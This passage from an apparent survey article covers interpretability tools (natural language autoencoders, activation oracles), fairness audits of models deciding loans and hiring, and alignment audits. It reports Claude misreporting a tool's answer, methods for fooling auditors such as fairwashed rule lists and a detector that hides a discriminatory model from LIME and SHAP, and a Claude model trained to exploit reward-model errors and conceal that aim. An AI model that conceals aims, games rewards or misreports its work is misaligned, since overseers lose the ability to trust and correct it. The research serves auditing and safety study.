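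The verbalizer's text suggested that Claude had computed 491 before calling the tool and later used this stored answer instead of the tool's output. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude read the problem. Claude's final answer drew on both the stored answer and the tool's result, but more strongly on the stored answer.

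The text also mentioned deception and an incorrect answer, but only at the position where Claude gave the misreported number. Because no such references appeared earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

The evidence for the stored answer is better than the evidence about deception. The graph supports the stored answer independently of the verbalizer. The evidence against a plan to deceive is a lack of references to one in the verbalizer's text, which covers one layer and may leave things out. The evidence for a plan is weaker still, because the references appear at a single position, and the team gives more weight to claims that recur at several.

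### Rewriting a rhyme

The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by intervention. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers edited that text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. The difference, Δ, is a direction from "rabbit" towards "mouse". They then added it to Claude's real activation at the line break:

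new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The last fraction scales Δ to a length of 1, and α sets the size of the change relative to the length of h. With a large enough α, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The test shows that the activation at the line break can influence the rhyme and that the verbalizer's text identified a relevant part of it. It doesn't show that the whole description was right. When the researchers replaced the activation outright with one reconstructed from the edited text, Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme did not change. The same replacement worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The researchers suspect that in Opus 4.6 the plan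 matters most at another layer, is spread over several positions, or is not reconstructed accurately enough.

### How many of the claims are true

A description can identify the right rhyme and still make many false claims. The text at the line break also quoted lines about a white jacket and painting in the summer, which weren't in the prompt. To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had another model check each claim against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Most false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

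Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring positions. Researchers can use this as a rough filter, but neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it could easily repeat a mistake. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming findings by other methods. It also warns that the verbalizer may invent claims about the model's reasoning, which no one can check against the original text.

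The share of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training, even though false claims shouldn't help the reconstructor. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but only on average.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more direct test, using Anthropic's published code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, the experimenters had Claude write deliberately false descriptions for the warm start, and then trained as usual. They counted how many of the verbalizer's claims were true of the text:

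| Descriptions in the warm start | Fraction explained after training | True claims after warm start | True claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's usual guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two verbalizers' reconstructions were almost equally good, although one verbalizer made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Training also made the normal verbalizer less truthful. One reason the reconstructions were so similar may be that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder whose warm start covered only that last part of each description still explained 67% of the variance.

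In another version, the experimenters added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description. The sentence disappeared within the first eighth of the main training. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor tell them apart. The false descriptions persisted because they varied with the text, so the reconstructor could learn which activations they went with.

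These experiments used a small, older model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used for its own version for that model. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder's sentences were true far more often, so the percentages probably don't apply to it. It also explained less of the variance (0.61), which is further evidence that good reconstruction is not the same as producing true sentences.

To reward true claims directly, Bazzani and Mossing had a judge check the verbalizer's claims near the end of training. The verbalizer got extra reward for claims the judge could confirm and a penalty for those the judge could refute. This made its claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague, describing an advertisement for a Korean language event as an "academic event or presentation announcement".

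They also found that the text can contain useful information that the model does not give when asked. Qwen3-8B tried to guess a blog author's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations than from the original documents. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the documents alone, so the advantage may be limited to weaker models.

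### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that the problem lies in the scoring. They imagine a description that contains a list of words that trigger an activation, such as "sorry", and a claim that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list *identifies* the activation, and the claim *characterizes* what it does. If the list is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the claim doesn't lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, lowers the score only as much as the new words happen to change the reconstruction. A description can therefore score well while being wrong about the activation's role, which an explanation is supposed to provide.

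The team changed Claude's output by editing descriptions of its internal states. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme, and in another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" changed which numbers Claude chose, although neither word would appear in its answer. So the words in a description can correspond to something that affects Claude's output.

Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence came from altering the model and observing its output, not from the reconstruction score. They also think the interventions don't fully support the descriptions. If adding the "penalty" direction changes Claude's choice, the activation is causally connected to the choice. But the activation could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since the edit would have the same effect in each case.

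This objection to the score seems right, but it matters less for some claims than for others. If an activation contains a planned rhyme, a description that gives the wrong rhyme will probably lead to a worse reconstruction, so the score provides some check on claims about plans. It provides a much weaker check on claims about purpose, such as whether the model repeated 491 out of habit or in order to deceive.

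Denamganaï measured how well the reconstructor distinguishes true descriptions from false ones. The reconstructor tried to rebuild an activation from the verbalizer's description of it, and then from the description of a different activation. The right description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then compared the right description with a copy in which one claim was changed, for example "trademark" to "copyright". The original gave the closer reconstruction only 60% of the time, which, with 35 conversations, is not clearly better than the 50% expected from chance.

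The result fits the objection, but Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's original claims were true. If only a small minority are true, as *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found for nearly the same model, many comparisons may have been between two false claims. The changed claims were also about the conversation, so the experiment did not test claims about what an activation does, which Šekrst and Geld care about most.

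Two other results concern causes more directly. In their study of edited prompts, Karvonen and colleagues checked whether the verbalizer's text said that a feature of the prompt caused the model's behaviour. The text nearly always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing had a judge read descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations and decide whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The judge's performance improved early in the autoencoder's training, but neither longer training nor a better design improved it further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

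How much of the objection remains depends on whether researchers have another way to test the description. For the rhyme and the rigged tool, they could confirm part of it. For a suspected hidden aim or for evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is being tested), nobody knows the right answer in advance. Šekrst and Geld propose separating the identifying and characterizing parts of each description and editing the characterizing part. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, as they did with the rhyme, and see whether the model behaves as it would if the claim were true. This would rule out some false claims, but it could not distinguish a belief from a tendency that responds to the same edit.

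### Asking questions about an activation

A natural language autoencoder describes whatever helps rebuild the activation, which may not be what an auditor wants to know. An auditor can ask a specific question with an *activation oracle*, a language model that takes an activation and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and answers it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts, and predicted the words just before or after the activation.

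The team then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. In one game, the researchers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internal states. In another test, they trained models on invented people's biographies and recorded activations while the models read only a person's name. The oracles correctly gave facts such as the person's favourite food 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but the text the models had just read did not contain the answers.

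An activation oracle can appear to succeed through *text inversion*, which means working out the nearby text from the activation and answering from that text, as anyone with the transcript could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to text inversion. It also reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles confidently made up details when asked for specifics.

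Text inversion can't explain everything a verbalizer writes, because its output can differ even when the prompt is the same. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes giving the same prompt to three versions of a model, each trained to keep a different secret word. A single verbalizer, trained only on the original model, gave a different answer for each version. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping versions. The verbalizer's description of the difference revealed most of the secret words.

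The question put to an oracle is also a clue to the expected answer. An oracle asked whether a model is lying can give a believable reply without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10%. They give more weight to a theme that a verbalizer mentions when no question has suggested it.

Repeating the question helps to filter out guesses. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle the same question ten times in the secret-word game and kept an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only a fifth of the cases remained. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that agreement across twenty replies was the best guide to how far to trust a free-text answer.

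Agreement does not rule out a consistent blind spot. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that, after further training, failed to name a particular concept, usually while answering confidently. The concept was still present in the oracles' own activations, and disabling some of their later layers let them name it again.

### Can a model report its own states?

The verbalizer begins as a copy of the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the method works partly because language models already have some ability to put their activations into words. If so, a model might be able to report its own states without a second copy.

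Researchers can test whether a model can report its internal states by adding the activation pattern for a known concept while the model runs, then asking whether it notices anything. As with a planted fault, they know the right answer in advance. A 2025 study by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, cited by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, found that models can sometimes report the change and name the concept. But adding a concept also makes related words more likely, so a model might name it without having detected any change. A report is more convincing if the model mentions a change before it writes any related word.

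Bazzani and Mossing adapted this experiment to test the verbalizer. They added concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and checked whether its descriptions mentioned them. The verbalizer named the concepts more reliably from activations at layers 12 and 18 than from those at layer 24, even though it was trained only on layer 24. A version that received activations from 28 layers at once was more sensitive to the added concepts. A description may therefore omit a concept because the activations came from the wrong layer.

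Some evidence also suggests that models have access to information about themselves that other models lack. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues cite work by Belinda Li and others, who trained models to explain parts of their own computation, including the effects of interventions. The models explained their own computation better than a different model could. This agrees with the earlier finding by Plunkett and colleagues that models can partly report preferences researchers trained into them.

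Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for using a verbalizer instead of asking the model. A model answering a follow-up question can reread the whole conversation and draw conclusions it had not drawn at the time, and it may answer dishonestly. The verbalizer receives only one activation, and its reward depends on describing that activation fully. Šekrst and Geld reply that honesty isn't enough, since the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study were presumably sincere when they gave the wrong reasons for their choices.

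Some states may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can find it in the activations. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of that model might also be unable to name it.

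## Audits for discrimination

Verbalizers and activation oracles need a model's activations, which an outside auditor rarely gets. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that the known outside audits of leading commercial models had mostly consisted of sending inputs and reading outputs. An auditor checking a bank's loan model for discrimination may get even less, such as explanations prepared by the bank. The bank chooses which explanations to show her, and it benefits if the model looks fair.

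### Fairwashing

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced its title as a term for creating a false impression that a model is fair. In their hypothetical case, a group of people complains about a company's decisions and demands to know how its model made them. The company offers a simple model that imitates the complicated one. Many simple models imitate it about equally well, and some look much fairer than the original.

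The researchers' program, LaundryML, searches for these. Each candidate is a *rule list*, a short series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. The program looks for the list that makes this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the original model decide differently. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' approval rates under the list. A larger β gives more weight to looking fair and less to imitating the model, and λ keeps the list short. After finding the best list, the program excludes one of that list's conditions and searches again. The researchers generated 50 lists per run, from which a dishonest company could pick the most convenient.

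A small example shows why this works. Suppose a bank's model approves 30 of 50 applicants from one ethnic group and 20 of 50 from another, so the approval rates are 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points. A rule list makes the same decisions, except that it refuses three more people from the first group and approves three more from the second. Its approval rates are 54% and 46%, a gap of 8 points, yet it agrees with the model on 94 of the 100 decisions.

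If two groups are the same size, a list can hide a gap between their approval rates of up to twice the share of decisions on which it differs from the model. It can hide a larger gap if one group is small. If a minority makes up a tenth of applicants, changing 1% of all decisions can move its approval rate by 10 points. An auditor who accepts a list because it matches 99% of the model's decisions could therefore miss a large gap.

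Aïvodji and colleagues tried LaundryML on two datasets. On US census data, the model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, with a 13-point gap between men and women. The best rule list agreed with the model on 90.8% of people and had a gap of 5.8 points. On records of offenders in Florida, the model had a 17-point racial gap. The best list had a gap of 8 points but agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time, and an auditor might well reject a list that disagrees with the model on a quarter of its decisions.

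Misleading a single applicant is easier, because the list only has to give the right decision for her and look fair among people similar to her. The researchers tried to explain unfavourable results for women in the census data, and for each woman they found a list with no gap when β was at its highest setting.

The lists imitated the model slightly less well on people outside the complaining group, which suggested a way to detect them. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that this wouldn't work. On four datasets, they built simple models that were less than half as unfair as the originals but still agreed with them more than 81% of the time on the offender records and more than 90% on the other three. These models imitated the originals about as well on new people, and they also imitated other models trained for the same task. The highest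 agreement is less impressive because there was less unfairness to hide in those cases. On the credit card data, the original approval gap was only 2 or 3 points.

One proposed check is to calculate the range of unfairness among all simple models that imitate the original well. If that range runs from very fair to very unfair, the simple model the company chose to show is not evidence that the original is fair.

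### Hiding a factor from LIME and SHAP

An auditor might instead insist on running LIME or SHAP herself, but a dishonest developer can fool both. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided real cases by race or gender alone, yet LIME and SHAP could still attribute the decisions to innocuous factors.

These methods run the model on altered copies of an application, and the trick is to add a detector that recognizes the copies. The copies often contain combinations that real applications don't, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. The system uses the discriminatory model on inputs the detector classes as real and a harmless model on the rest. The attribution method therefore mostly describes the harmless model, not the one that decides real applications. *SHLIME* (2025) repeats the experiment on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants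 and tests ways of making the two methods harder to fool.

Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no post-hoc explanation can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They give the example of two applicants who are identical except for their protected group. The model approves both, so their outcomes show no sign of discrimination, but the model counts debt more heavily against one of them. A post-hoc method might reveal this difference, but explanations that show no difference would not prove that the model treats the groups alike.

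As in debugging, an explanation can still give an auditor a lead. If LIME indicates that a bank's model relies on ethnicity, the auditor has good reason to investigate, because the bank has no motive to fake that result.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Aïvodji and colleagues argued in 2019 that European law left a loophole because it did not define a valid explanation. The EU's Court of Justice clarified the right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and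 that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a fairwashed rule list, since the company never used the list to decide anything. But the applicant can't easily tell whether the explanation she receives is true. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see and can check the explanation more easily than she can.

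Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the decision's main elements. It covers uses such as credit scoring and hiring, but does not expressly mention accuracy. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on which systems count as high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for these uses. Because Article 86 depends on that classification, a postponement would make it uncertain how much an applicant can rely on it before then.

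The American rules on credit refusals are the most explicit about faithfulness because they require lenders to give accurate reasons. Under the official commentary, a lender must disclose a factor it actually considered even if the applicant would not see how it relates to her creditworthiness. But the commentary also allows several ways of picking the main reasons from a credit score, such as comparing the applicant with the average applicant or with those who only just passed. These baselines can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The law therefore requires accuracy but does not specify which claim about the model must be accurate.

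### The access an auditor needs

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor should at least be able to run the model on inputs of her choice (*black-box access*). She can then measure the gap in approval rates from the system's actual decisions instead of relying on the company's rule list. She can also change an applicant's ethnic group and see whether the decision changes.

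Casper and colleagues consider *black-box access* insufficient for a rigorous audit. They distinguish it from *grey-box access*, which adds some internal information such as certain activations, and *white-box access*, which lets the auditor inspect and modify everything inside the model. *Outside-the-box access* covers information about how the company built and uses the system, such as its training data, source code and internal test results.

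One concern is that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying fault. The detector that fools LIME is an extreme case. An auditor with only black-box access can make this harder by using real applications and changing one detail at a time, while keeping the applicants believable. With access to the source code, the auditor could look for a detector directly.

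Companies worry that deeper access would let outsiders copy their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the company's computers, but preventing them from copying the model's parameters. They also recommend that every audit report state what access the auditors had. A clean result from 200 queries is much weaker evidence than one from a full inspection.

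### Identical résumés with different names

Black-box access is enough to show that a characteristic affects decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They gave the models real résumés and changed only the candidate's name and pronouns, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

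With short, simple prompts, the instructions worked and the differences in interview rates were small. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. For Mistral Small 24B, an openly available model, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Where there were gaps, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

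Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When the prompt included Meta's company description and asked for only a yes-or-no answer, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Phrases about diversity in the description of Meta's culture might have explained the direction of the gaps, but removing them left gaps of a similar size. An audit that used only one of these prompts could have missed the gaps.

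The researchers used keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o to look for mentions of race and gender in the commercial models' stated reasons. They found none in any condition with a statistically significant gap. They also read Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either there.

In one pair, Claude recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams", saying that her 20 years of experience and engineering degree outweighed a poorly formatted résumé. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, citing the format and his lack of experience at modern technology companies. Each explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

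Checking a model's written reasoning for prejudice can't reliably replace comparing its decisions. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested five openly available models on questions designed to elicit stereotypes. One example describes two people and asks which committed a crime, without enough information to tell. The correlation between bias in the models' written reasoning and bias in their answers was below 0.6, though this figure depends on another language model's labels of which reasoning was biased. The reasoning text did have some influence, because giving the models unbiased reasoning made their answers less biased.

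### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the gaps by changing the models' activations. They needed white-box access for this, so they used four openly available models instead of the commercial ones.

They first collected activations from a separate set of invented scenarios, in which people differed by race or gender. For each layer, they calculated the average activation for each group, m₁ and m₂. The difference between the averages gives a direction that distinguishes the groups:

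d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

where s is how much each number in the activation normally varies, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. They scaled d to a length of 1 and called the result u. The position of any activation v along this direction is v · u, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The neutral point is halfway between the groups' average positions:

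b = (m₁ · u + m₂ · u) / 2

While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves each activation to the neutral point:

new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers. The average is (3, 1) for white candidates and (1, 1) for Black candidates, and both numbers normally vary by 1. The direction u is then (1, 0), and the neutral point b is 2. The edit changes both a Black candidate's activation of (1.4, 5) and a white candidate's activation of (2.7, 5) to (2, 5). The first number no longer distinguishes them, and the second is unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied corrections for both race and gender at every layer and every position in the text.

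The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1. It also reduced the gap when the résumés contained no name but mentioned membership of an alumni group. In that test, the models had favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The preference alone doesn't prove that the models were inferring race, because universities also differ in prestige and other ways. But the edit neutralized a race direction derived from scenarios unrelated to these universities, so the smaller gap is good evidence that the models' representation of race accounted for much of the preference.

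The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, with the largest drop for Gemma 3 12B. That model's overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0% in the realistic setting. The researchers say such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but this can't account for all of the 13.5-point rise. Closing a 12-point gap by bringing one group up to the other's rate would raise the average by only 6 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general.

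Karvonen and Marks showed that commercial models omitted race from their stated reasons, and that a representation of race in the activations of open models affected those models' decisions. Both findings could plausibly hold for the same model, but Karvonen and Marks did not test this.

### Searching for factors nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks tested race and gender because they already suspected them. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unverbalized factors, including ones that auditors might not think of. Their program needs only black-box access and works in five steps:

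1. It groups similar applications, and a language model reads 30 representative ones and suggests factors that might affect decisions.
2. Another language model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without or with its opposite. A third rejects factors whose versions also differ in other ways.
3. The program drops any factor that the tested model already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
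4. It gives the model both versions of a sample of applications and counts the changed decisions. It repeats this with larger samples and stops early if the result becomes clear or looks hopeless.
5. It reports a factor if the effect is statistically significant and the model cited the factor in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

McNemar's test checks whether the effect is statistically significant, using only the pairs where the decision changed. Suppose an auditor gives the model 200 loan applications, each with and without a sentence saying the applicant is religious. The model approves both versions of 120 and refuses both versions of 60. Of the remaining 20, it approves 15 only with the sentence and 5 only without it. The sentence raises the approval rate by (15 − 5) / 200, or 5 percentage points.

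If the sentence made no difference, each of the 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would then be about 4%. This probability, called the *p-value*, would pass the usual 5% threshold if religion were the only factor tested. But someone who tests 50 irrelevant factors can expect two or three to pass by chance. The program therefore divides the threshold by the number of factors. With 50 factors, the threshold is 0.1%, and this result fails. The same proportions in a sample four times as large would pass, with a p-value of about 0.001%.

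Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2025 and since surpassed, on three tasks. The models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit university applicants. The program found these unverbalized factors:

| Factor | Direction of the effect | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Favoured women | All three tasks |
| Race or ethnicity | Favoured minority applicants | All three tasks |
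| Religion | Favoured minority religions | Loans, in Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Quality of English | Favoured fluent English | Loans, in three models |
| Tone | Favoured formal writing | Loans, in two models |
| Spanish | Favoured Spanish speakers | Hiring, in QwQ-32B |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues call them "biases", but they use the word for any systematic effect of a factor on decisions, fair or unfair. A bank might defend a preference for clear English in some circumstances, but would find it much harder to defend a preference for one religion. The researchers describe each result as something for an auditor to investigate, not as a finding of discrimination.

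They don't know why the effects run in these directions. One hypothesis is that companies trained the models to avoid disadvantaging minorities and women, and that the models overcorrect. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, so an auditor can't assume that a result from American résumés applies in another country. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on Singaporean résumés that contained no names but mentioned languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models tended to favour résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, while those associated with Malay and Indian candidates did worst. Some of these details, such as membership of a robotics club, might suggest useful skills. But when only the stated language differed, the version associated with Chinese candidates still won most often in all four models tested.

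Asking the models in the Singapore study to explain their decisions did not reliably narrow the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups. On average, the gap rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points when the models compared two résumés directly, though some models improved.

### How much the models left out

In the main loan example, which covered 2,500 applications, adding a sentence about religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

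The 12.4% is not as low as it seems, because Claude answered each version only once and, as in the hint tests, many of the decisions probably changed by chance. The published p-value implies that about 350 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 in favour of the majority. If the 130 changed by chance, about 130 of the 220 probably did too, which leaves around 90 caused by religion. A model that cited religion every time it mattered would then cite it in only about a quarter of the changed decisions. Claude still fell well short of that. But a quarter is below the program's 30% limit, so the program could wrongly report an openly cited factor as unverbalized.

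The same model's result for ethnicity is more convincing. It approved minority applicants at a rate 6 percentage points higher, but cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of changed decisions. By the same calculation, about 150 decisions changed and ethnicity caused around 90 of them, so a model that always cited its reasons would have mentioned ethnicity in most of the 150.

One pair involved a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income suspiciously high for his occupation, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved the loan.

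The program can also miss factors because it counts a factor as cited even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions it sometimes called them irrelevant. If such a factor influenced the decision anyway, the denial would be false, but the program would still count the factor as cited and drop it. The program found no unverbalized factors for Grok in university admissions, but race or gender may still have affected Grok's decisions there.

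Factors that models cite also matter to an auditor, because a rejected candidate may have as much reason to object to them as to unstated ones. In a follow-up test, better English in a job application raised the interview rate by 21.5 points, far more than any effect in the table. The program did not report this effect because the model cited English in 79% of its responses.

To check that the program could find hidden factors, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants and conceal it. The program found 34 of the 40 hidden factors and correctly identified the direction of the bias each time. It also correctly excluded all 40 factors that the model was told to cite openly. However, the researchers told the secretly biased model to always approve or reject applicants based on the hidden factor, and an effect that strong is much easier to detect than one of 3 or 4 points.

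### Showing an effect and finding its cause

Paired inputs give the most direct evidence that a factor affects decisions, and they require no access to the model's internals. The auditor's main problem is making sure the two versions differ only in the factor she is testing, since changing a name may also suggest a different age or social class.

Arcuschin and colleagues used more résumé pairs to test whether the preference for Spanish speakers was a preference for people with language skills or for an ethnic group associated with Spanish. They tried fluent French, German and Mandarin on the same résumés, with four models and 200 pairs for each language. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 percentage points. French and German had little effect on average, and Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. This suggests that ethnicity played a part, but none of the results passed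 the program's strict threshold.

Internal edits address the question more directly. If neutralizing a model's representation of ethnicity removed its preference for Spanish speakers but left its knowledge of Spanish intact, language skill alone would be unlikely to explain the preference. The edit has a similar problem to paired inputs, though, because Karvonen and Marks found their direction by comparing groups of people. The direction could include anything else that differed between the groups in those scenarios. The change in Gemma's overall interview rate also shows that an edit can affect more than its target.

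For an applicant who claims that she was refused because of her ethnicity, the paired test is usually more useful than the internal edit. It can show that the bank's model treats applications differently when only ethnicity differs, and the bank would have to answer for that regardless of the mechanism. Because the model's answers vary between runs, the auditor should run both versions of her application many times before drawing a conclusion about her case. The internal edit is more useful to the bank's developers, who have to remove the effect and need to know whether they have removed its cause or only hidden it from the test.

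## Audits for hidden aims before release

An auditor who suspects discrimination can change one detail of an application and see whether the decision changes. A hidden aim is harder to catch this way, because it can produce good behaviour. Suppose two models refuse to help with a fraud, and both write that fraud harms people. One refuses for that reason, while the other refuses because refusals score well in training or because the request looks like a test. The two may not behave differently until after release, when nobody is scoring or testing them.

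An *alignment audit* checks a model for hidden aims before release. Nobody knows a commercial model's real aims well enough to verify an audit's findings, so researchers practise on models that have been deliberately given a hidden aim. Much of this research comes from Anthropic, which audits its own models with its own tools.

### A planted aim and four teams

Developers usually train language models partly with a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models make systematic errors, so a language model can score well by exploiting the errors instead of helping the user. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe how they deliberately gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the aim of exploiting these errors.

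Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe how it acquired the aim. It first learned from invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from a harmless preference for recipes with chocolate to a harmful aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal this. The model also began to act more often on the other five, for example by ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. Separate habits would probably not have spread like this, so the model seems to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

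Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's internal settings and samples of its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send prompts and failed despite extensive efforts. Because there were only four teams, and the three that succeeded had both the settings and the data, the results can't show which kind of access mattered more.

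One successful method was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had been trained to conceal its aim only when writing as the assistant, so the messages it wrote as the user occasionally revealed the aim. Marks's team found information about the errors in 1.2% of these messages, and in 11.4% of samples when the model continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person.

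Better training in concealment can close this gap. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same aim in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained the model to resist automated attempts to extract a confession. Both tricks failed almost every time after that. A ready-made sparse autoencoder had a feature that was active when the model exploited several of the errors. But in the original Llama, that feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers don't know whether it would have helped an auditor. Marks took part in the replication, so it was not independent.

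### The aim inside the model

Anthropic researchers also traced the original model's computation with attribution graphs. They found a feature that, in ordinary text, was active almost only in discussions of the invented Oxford study or the errors it described. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as a conversation with an assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. Without that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the 52 preferences. The model therefore represented the errors whenever it acted as an assistant, even when none of them was relevant.

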